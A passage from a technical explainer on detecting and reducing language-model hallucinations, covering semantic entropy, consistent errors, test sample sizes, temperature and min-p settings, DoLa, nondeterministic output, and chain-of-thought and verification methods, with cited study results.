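| Serving fault | Error comes and goes with the server or the time | Sometimes wrong too | Often very low probability on a sound build | Another server or build doesn't reproduce it |

Real cases can combine failures from different rows. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.25, the greedy reply is right, but about five in 20 samples will be Sydney. Those errors are partly bad luck in sampling and partly the result of the model giving Sydney too much probability.

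### Semantic entropy

Nobody can read 20 answers to every question users ask. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) automates the check for scatter. The method aims to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw would have given a different answer. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

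The method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. If $P(c)$ is the share of the probability that belongs to meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

The standard version computes $P(c)$ by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. A simpler version counts the answers in each group instead, so it needs no access to probabilities, and it works about as well.

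Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia include six that mean Canberra ("Canberra", "It's Canberra" and so on), three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded sentences would score 2.30 even if they all gave Canberra as the answer.

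The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others. The method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models were from the Llama 2 generation and had 7 to 70 billion weights, and semantic entropy scored about the same on small and large ones.

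For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them afresh. Resampling whole paragraphs would not have worked, because one version might discuss a person's family and another their career.

A signal can also get a high AUROC just by tracking how difficult the questions are. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used a simplified form of semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. On grade-school mathematics, it identified the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. It also scored well on invented arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question did equally well without running any model. On the grade-school problems, semantic entropy did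 much better than a comparable measure of difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its score there.

Another drawback is the computation required, since the software has to generate ten answers to check one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, used more samples, comparing 50 answers across ten temperatures, but their combined method's AUROC on three small models still ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. Comparing samples is also harder in principle for multi-step reasoning, because valid solutions can take different routes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, therefore score a single answer by how close the model's activations came to favouring a different token. In one test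 on commonsense questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for ordinary token probabilities.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if every answer were "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learnt from training data. Later work has tried to find out how common such errors are.

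Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. On four open models, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent ones with only 0.36 to 0.54. This drop was inevitable, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and they had selected errors that showed none. Average token probability also did poorly on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, other errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

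A second model can help catch self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. When the models disagree, you know which answers to look up, but not which model is right.

Misconceptions that many people share are hard to detect with semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58. The wrong answers scattered only slightly more than the right ones.

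The problem persists in newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, which is at best slightly better than guessing.

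The grouping may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other, and two financial summaries that differ in one name or figure can look nearly identical by that measure. The 99% came from financial summaries. On the same summaries, a score that used the degrees of similarity without grouping the answers reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for the standard score, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

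Token probabilities reveal some of the errors that grouping misses. A score that combined these probabilities across samples reached 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. But when all answers fell into one group, 21% to 56% of hallucinations, depending on the question set, had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it can give the right one under another prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only errors of this kind. In their main tests, between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training seems to make models more certain of such errors. Low semantic entropy is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer, though high semantic entropy is still a good reason to distrust one.

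### An audit of 1,000 replies

Suppose a company checks 1,000 of its assistant's replies, each to a different prompt, and finds 60 false, 8 incoherent and 2 hostile. (The numbers are invented.) It reruns each of those 70 prompts 20 times. For 45 of the 60 false replies, the same falsehood appears in nearly every rerun. For the other 15, it appears only sometimes. The 8 incoherent replies rarely recur. The 2 hostile replies come from long conversations and recur whenever the company replays those conversations.

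Better decoding can therefore fix at most 15 falsehoods and the 8 incoherent replies, or 23 of the 70. If it fixed them all, the share of bad replies would fall from 7.0% to 4.7%, and the share of false ones from 6.0% to 4.5%. The real gain will probably be smaller, because the model may not have learned the answer in some of the 15 cases, and greedy decoding would then just pick one of the wrong answers.

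The 45 need a different remedy. To sort them, the next step is to reword the questions, supply documents and ask a second model. For the 2 hostile replies, the next step is to examine how the conversations developed. Changing the temperature won't help with either group unless it makes the model's preferred answer less likely, which would also damage the other 930 replies.

The 15 occasional falsehoods may also come from a larger group of prompts that sometimes get false replies. If 300 of the company's prompts each have a 5% chance of a false reply, an audit will find about 15 falsehoods, and the next audit will find a mostly different 15. Rewriting the first 15 prompts would achieve little, because the other 285 would still have the same problem. To check for this, the company should also rerun some of the prompts whose replies were good.

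### How large a test must be

As with rare abusive replies, a test that finds no failures only limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. After *n* clean replies, the limit is the rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This bound holds with 95% confidence. For 1,000 replies without a failure, it is 0.3%, the figure given earlier. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such replies, and one failure in 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%.

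Comparing two versions takes more replies than most people expect. To tell a failure rate of $p_1$ from a rate of $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

replies. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 6% and 4% the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.0948 / 0.0004$, or about 1,900 replies per version. With only 1,000 per version, the company would miss the improvement almost half the time. Detecting the best that decoding could do for falsehoods in the audit, a fall from 6% to 4.5%, would take about 3,500 per version. Halving the hostile replies from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500.

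Running both versions on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because prompts that fail under both versions or neither add no noise to the comparison. If 2.5% of prompts fail only with the old version and 0.5% fail only with the new one, about 600 prompts are enough to detect the same difference of two percentage points.

A test needs many prompts, even if it samples each one many times. Sampling 100 prompts 20 times each produces 2,000 replies, but if most errors recur, as 45 of the 60 did in the audit, those replies measure the overall failure rate little better than 100 would.

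## Choosing temperature and truncation settings

Decoding settings are the easiest remedy to try, because a developer can change one by editing a single number in a request and can quickly change it back. But they only help where the model already gives a good token enough probability. In the invented audit of 1,000 replies, they could have helped with at most 23 of the 70 bad ones.

The usual advice for factual work is to set the temperature to zero. This is reasonable for short questions, but with long documents it can make a model repeat itself endlessly.

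### Four temperatures, 35 models

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this advice on 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion weights, using 172 billion tokens in total. Each model answered questions about a set of documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each temperature.

Roig made the documents by filling templates from a database, so a program could check every answer without a second model as judge. Some questions asked about things that none of the documents mention, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer to such a question is invented. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong.

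The document sets came in three lengths (32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens) and the models ran on several kinds of chip, which gave 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. For each one, Roig recorded which temperature did best:

| Measure | Zero was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Finding a fact in one document | 47% | 53% |
| Combining facts from several documents | 57% | 43% |
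| Avoiding fabrication | 47% | 53% |

The counts in the last row don't support Roig's reading that temperature zero can increase hallucination for most models. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would give the best result about 75% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because runs at temperature zero largely repeat one another, which makes their average noisier and more likely to come out best or worst. A figure of 53% is therefore very weak evidence that a higher temperature reduces fabrication, and the 60% for accuracy favours zero more than it seems to.

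At 32,000 tokens, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by only about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. The gap was largest on questions that combine several documents, reaching 12 points for one model.

The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. With documents of the same length, accuracy ranged from 25% to 97% across models, and each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature ranged from 1% to 78%. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts (91% and 90%), but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the trap questions and Llama to 50%. Document length also mattered a lot. The typical model lost ten points of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at the shortest length to 70% at the longest. A developer whose assistant invents answers should try another model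 or shorter documents before adjusting the temperature.

*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) found a similar result in a much smaller experiment. Across three small models tested on TruthfulQA, the instructions in the prompt affected accuracy significantly, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect.

Roig's study is limited to questions in English about documents and to open models available at the end of 2025. It tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, where a good compromise might lie. Roig, its only author, works at a company, Kamiwaza AI, and used his own test method, which nobody has checked against another.

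### Endless loops at temperature zero

The clearest effect of temperature in Roig's data is on loops. Roig counted the replies that ran into the maximum length, which mostly means that the model was repeating itself. These are the percentages for some of the worst-affected models:

| Model and document length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
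| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In the study, GLM 4.7's loop rate was 48 times as high at temperature 0 as at 1, partly because the rate at 1 was almost zero. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was only 7, but raising the temperature from 0 to 1 prevented loops in 12 of every 100 replies, compared with 2.5 for GLM 4.7.

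The likely cause is the repetition feedback that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. Longer documents seem to give a model more chances to fall into a loop. At 32,000 tokens, most models had few or no loops at any temperature, so looping is no reason to avoid temperature zero for short prompts.

For long documents, Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. In the table, 0.7 helps much more than 0.4. Another option is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Roig proposes it for future work but didn't test it.

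### Where a rising temperature starts to hurt

An older study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on a 100-question multiple-choice exam. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature setting. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. Renze and Guven recommended a temperature of 0 because it didn't reduce accuracy and made results easier to reproduce.

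That doesn't contradict Roig's two-point differences, because a 100-question exam is too small to detect them. Multiple-choice questions are also short, so they would rarely cause the loops Roig saw.

On a larger exam with GPT-3.5, two of the ten subjects did show significant differences. At temperature zero, the model tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures it got the same question right on some attempts. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. We would expect this if greedy decoding raises a 60% chance of a right answer to 100% and lowers a 40% chance to 0%.

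Above 1 the picture changes. Renze and Guven took only GPT-3.5 that far, and its accuracy fell quickly, reaching zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent. Li and colleagues tested 12 open models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9 and found that the breaking point depends on size. The ability to follow instructions barely changed up to 1 and then dropped abruptly:

| Model size | Where instruction-following dropped |
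|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion weights | Between 1.0 and 1.3 |
| 6 to 13 billion | Between 1.3 and 1.6 |
| 40 to 80 billion | Between 1.6 and 1.9 |

The best temperature also depends on the task. Translation suffered most at high temperatures and did best near zero. In creative writing, the medium and large models scored highest at 1.3, though the scores came from GPT-3.5, whose reliability as a judge of fiction is questionable. The models tested date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the exact temperatures at which their output broke down may not apply to current models.

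The tail of unlikely tokens can explain why the drop is so sudden. Take the earlier tail of 50,000 bad tokens with a probability of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ each, or 1% together, and give the other 99% to one good token. At temperature *T*, the bad tokens' share becomes

$$t_T = \frac{50{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{-7})^{1/T}}{50{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{-7})^{1/T} + 0.99^{1/T}}$$

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
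|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bad tokens | 0.001% | 1% | 12% | 63% | 96% |

As the temperature rises, each bad token stays very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability soon exceeds that of the good one. A model with a thinner tail can tolerate a higher temperature. If the bad tokens together have 0.1% of the probability at a temperature of 1, instead of 1%, their share rises to only 2% at 1.2 and 27% at 1.5. This may be why larger models break down at higher temperatures than smaller ones.

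Li and colleagues also built a program that predicts what kind of task a prompt contains and picks the temperature that had worked best for that kind. On three language-understanding tasks, this raised the average accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 25% at a fixed temperature of 1 to 49%. The gain was about one percentage point for a model with 8 billion weights and zero for the much larger Mixtral, so tuning the temperature is most worthwhile for very small models.

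### The dispute over min-p

Top-p is poor at removing bad tokens when the temperature is high. In the example above, the good token's probability falls to 37% at a temperature of 1.5. If the software applies temperature before truncation, top-p at 0.9 keeps about 42,000 bad tokens to reach 90%, and together they have a 59% chance of being sampled. Min-p at 0.1 removes all the bad tokens, because it cuts any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which here is 3.7%.

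This is the case for min-p that Nguyen and colleagues make, and their benchmark results fit it. With Mistral 7B on grade-school mathematics, they measured these accuracies:

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p and top-p both do best on arithmetic at a temperature of 0.7, where they are about equal. Min-p is far better at 1.5, but that temperature is a poor choice for anyone who wants correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26% at a temperature of 2, about the 25% expected from guessing, and top-p scored 6%.

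A high temperature makes more sense for fiction, where variety is valuable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling without truncation, a third of the total. They ran 12 separate comparisons of min-p with top-p and plain sampling. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including one where top-p had a *p* of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and gave very uniform stories.

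Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study and added the missing scores to their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that min-p again had an advantage only in conditions where all the stories scored worse than they did elsewhere.

The other objection is unequal tuning. Someone who tries ten settings of one rule and one setting of another will probably get a better top score from the first, even if the rules are equally good. In one comparison, where a language model judged the writing, min-p was tuned about twice as much as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each rule the same number of tries on the mathematics problems, with nine models and 31 temperatures, and min-p's advantage disappeared. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

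Schaeffer and colleagues examined only this evidence and accept that it weakly suggests a benefit at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues also say that the developers of another sampling rule have reproduced min-p's benchmark gains at medium and high temperatures. Min-p is therefore a sensible safeguard for someone who wants a high temperature anyway, but there is no good reason to switch to it at ordinary temperatures.

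### Decoding built for factuality

Some decoding rules aim at false statements directly. Factual-nucleus sampling is top-p with a *p* that shrinks as a sentence goes on and resets when the next one begins:

$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p \cdot \lambda^{\,t-1})$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ is a number below 1 and $\omega$ is a floor on *p*. The rule lowers *p* as the sentence goes on because a sentence can open in many ways without being false, while a name or date near its end usually has to be one particular thing. With a starting *p* of 0.9, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 and a low floor, *p* shrinks to 0.53 by the sixth token. If the model has written "The capital of Australia is", with one token per word, and gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Canberra is the only candidate left. If the model ranked Sydney first, the same rule would make that wrong answer more likely.

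DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", can change the ranking itself. A network processes text in a long series of layers, and DoLa works out what the token probabilities would have been at an earlier layer. It then favours the tokens whose probability has grown most since:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log P_{\text{final}}(v) - \log P_{\text{early}}(v)$$

Suppose Sydney has a probability of 0.50 at both layers, while Canberra rises from 0.20 to 0.45. Greedy decoding picks Sydney. DoLa gives Sydney a score of 0 and Canberra 0.81, so it picks Canberra. The method relies on factual knowledge showing up mainly in the later layers. If a misconception becomes more probable in those layers instead, DoLa will favour it.

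The score also needs a safeguard, because an absurd token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million would outscore them both. DoLa therefore keeps only tokens whose probability is above a set fraction of the most likely token's, as min-p does. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which contrasts a strong model with a weak one, already used such a cutoff.

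### Why temperature zero still varies

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time, though people also choose it for that reason. Rounding errors produced the 80 different texts about Richard Feynman by changing which of two nearly tied tokens scored higher.

Long reasoning gives such near-ties more chances to affect the output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and number of requests run together. On a mathematics contest, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers to a given question varied by about 9,000 tokens. The contest has only 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied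 by about one point.

Most models run on 16-bit numbers, and the most common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead, the variation almost disappeared. Always doing the additions in the same order also works but slows the software. In a test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of their fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later implementation.

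That implementation also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Reusing the seed can reproduce a text exactly at any temperature, so a developer who controls the software can get repeatable output without greedy decoding and its loops. Customers of a commercial service have less control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI offers a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results, because changes to its systems can alter the output even at temperature zero.

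Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic output the default, since a single run per prompt hides rare failures such as toxic replies. They are right that developers should test with many samples, but their objection applies only to looking at one answer. With reproducible software, a developer can draw 100 varied samples and get the same 100 tomorrow.

### Settings by task

Default settings are a poor guide to what suits a task. Renze and Guven noted in 2024 that OpenAI's default temperature had risen from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1 for GPT-4 without explanation, and that OpenAI's researchers had used their "best-guess" temperature when testing GPT-4.

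The settings below are starting points based on the experiments above. A test on the actual model and task should overrule them.

| Task | Setting to try first | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Temperature 0 | The same misconception every time |
| Questions about long documents | Temperature 0.7 | An occasional wrong draw, and more loops than at 1 |
| Translation | Temperature just above 0 | Repetition in long texts |
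| Summaries and detailed instructions | Temperature below 1 | Errors that differ from run to run |
| Long step-by-step reasoning | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | An unlucky early step that spoils the answer |
| Fiction and brainstorming | Temperature 1 to 1.3, with top-p or min-p | Incoherence, above all in small models |
| Repeatable tests | A fixed seed on reproducible software | Slower replies, and missed rare failures if the test uses only one seed |

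## Chain-of-thought prompting

An instruction as short as "Think step by step" can make a model write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This can improve the model's probabilities, which decoding settings can't do.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the method famous in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The previous best was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers. The ability appeared only in sufficiently large models. Developers have since made chains part of training, and a reasoning model has learnt to write a long chain before its answer without a special prompt.

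### How written steps change the answer

If *q* is the question, *c* a chain of thought and *a* the final answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c)$$

The sampler first draws a chain of thought, then draws the answer from probabilities that depend on that chain. A good chain can make the right answer almost certain, even if the model would have given that answer a low probability straight after the question.

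Counting letters is a simple example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK in all ten trials. The word reaches the model as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts letters reliably. Its chain spells out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, goes through the letters in order, notes whether each is a D, and reaches a count of one. The chain replaces a hard step, going directly from four tokens to a count, with the easy steps of spelling the word and recognising each D.

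Easy steps can still go wrong. If R1 needs 16 steps (eight to spell the word and eight to check the letters) and each succeeds 99% of the time, all 16 succeed about 85% of the time, which is still far better than no right answers in ten.

Kalai and colleagues take the example as a sign that R1 is the better model for this task. But their prompt told the models to give no commentary, so V3 couldn't work through the problem in its reply, while R1 could still do so in the chain of thought it writes before replying. V3 might also have succeeded if it had been allowed to spell out the word.

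### Voting over several chains

A chain of thought is sampled at random, so one unlucky step can lead to a wrong answer on a question the model usually gets right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposes sampling several chains for the same question and taking the most common final answer.

Suppose each of three chains has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

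$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So voting raises the accuracy from 70% to 78%, and with enough chains it would approach 100%.

Chains from one model tend to share their errors, which limits how much voting helps. At the extreme, a model could be right every time on 70% of questions and wrong every time on the other 30%, and then voting would change nothing. In a milder case, the chains are right 80% of the time on four questions out of five and 30% of the time on the fifth, harder one. The average is still 70%, but a majority vote of three chains raises it to only 76%, and on the hard questions it lowers accuracy from 30% to 22%. If the wrong chains on the hard questions all agree on one answer, overall accuracy approaches 80%, not 100%, as the number of chains grows.

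With many chains, the vote picks the answer whose chains have the highest total probability. This removes errors caused by an unlucky sample, as greedy decoding does for a one-word answer, but it doesn't correct a misconception that the model ranks first. A right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. The chains have to differ, so the temperature can't be zero, and ten chains take about ten times as much compute as one.

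### Checking a draft with separate questions

Chain-of-verification uses the extra computation to check one answer instead of sampling many. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides the method into four steps, and the same model carries out all of them.

1. The model writes a draft: James Joyce, Iris Murdoch and C. S. Lewis.
2. It reads the question and the draft and writes checking questions, such as "Where was C. S. Lewis born?"
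3. It answers each checking question and compares the result with the draft. Lewis was born in Belfast, so that name is wrong.
4. It writes a new answer, with Bram Stoker in place of Lewis.

The third step has several versions. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the checking questions in one go, with the draft still in the prompt. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. This avoids the model's tendency to agree with text already written, which makes false claims snowball.

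It also helps that a direct question is often easier than the original one. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and confirmed that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked six models what these terms and names meant, the answers treated them as real 33% of the time. When they asked whether the things existed, the rate fell to 16%. Asking whether something exists could therefore catch many of these inventions, but not all.

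The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer to the checking question. A model that has learnt that Lewis was born in Dublin will confirm that error in its draft, and the error will then appear to the user to have passed a check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where the details often change. In such fields, the third step needs a source outside the model.

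### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

Chain-of-thought prompting can't supply a missing fact. If Kalai's birthday wasn't in the training data, a model can't work it out, however long it writes. But some facts that seem to be missing are in the model and are only hard for it to produce.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two cases with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it without reasoning after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ran in the opposite direction (for example, from the band's first venue to the band). Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known. It recovered at most 20% of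 the facts that didn't seem to be stored. Some of those may be lucky guesses or inferences, and the test for storage may have missed others.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training data, so the stored share is probably lower for obscure birthdays or the details of a company's products.

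Writing steps helps even with a question that has none, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that the network does more computation with every token it writes. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of short factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

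Real chains did better than the filler, and the other reason is that they mention related facts. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got him right. (The filler result is also a warning that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, a problem that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, calls unfaithfulness.)

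The related facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search and found that chains containing only true facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Models produce more false facts and more wrong answers on hard questions, which explains some of the gap. But even among chains for the same question, those with false facts led to a right answer less often.

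Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, asked Qwen3-8B trivia questions with its reasoning mode off and then on. Reasoning corrected a quarter of the wrong answers (11.7% of all questions) and spoiled one in seven of the right ones (7.5% of all questions). The chains of thought that spoiled right answers often contained phrases like "Wait, no, maybe that's not right". Two runs in the same mode would probably disagree on some questions too, so reasoning may not have caused all of the new errors.

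### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Much of the suspicion that they do comes from a table that OpenAI (2025) published with its models o3 and o4-mini. PersonQA, one of the company's own tests, contains questions about publicly available facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
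| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since small models store less knowledge. It wrote that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research. If the percentages are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 left 37 of every 100 PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong, so o3 was mostly guessing on the questions that o1 did not answer.

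But o1 is a reasoning model too, so the table can't tell us what reasoning does to hallucination. That takes a comparison between a reasoning model and a similar model without the reasoning, which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* The result depended on how the developers had trained the model to reason. These are some of the accuracies on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions:

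| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on chains, then reinforcement learning | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on chains, then reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 64.1% | 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 45.4% | 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on chains only | 63.2% | 47.2% |
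| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuning on chains only | 74.1% | 75.2% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved, and most of the others got worse on at least one of the two question sets. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards rather than human feedback. Yao and colleagues used models that other people had trained on different data and for different lengths of time, so the missing stage may not be the only cause of the worse results. They also counted every response without a correct answer as a hallucination, even when the model never reached an answer. In DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, 18% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA came with a chain of thought that kept returning to the same flawed idea.

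Two 2026 studies, by Calderon and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues, found that fully trained models recall more facts with reasoning on. The evidence on false statements is less favourable. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models often did worse than smaller general-purpose models at rejecting things that don't exist. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon also hallucinated at a higher rate with high reasoning effort than with medium.

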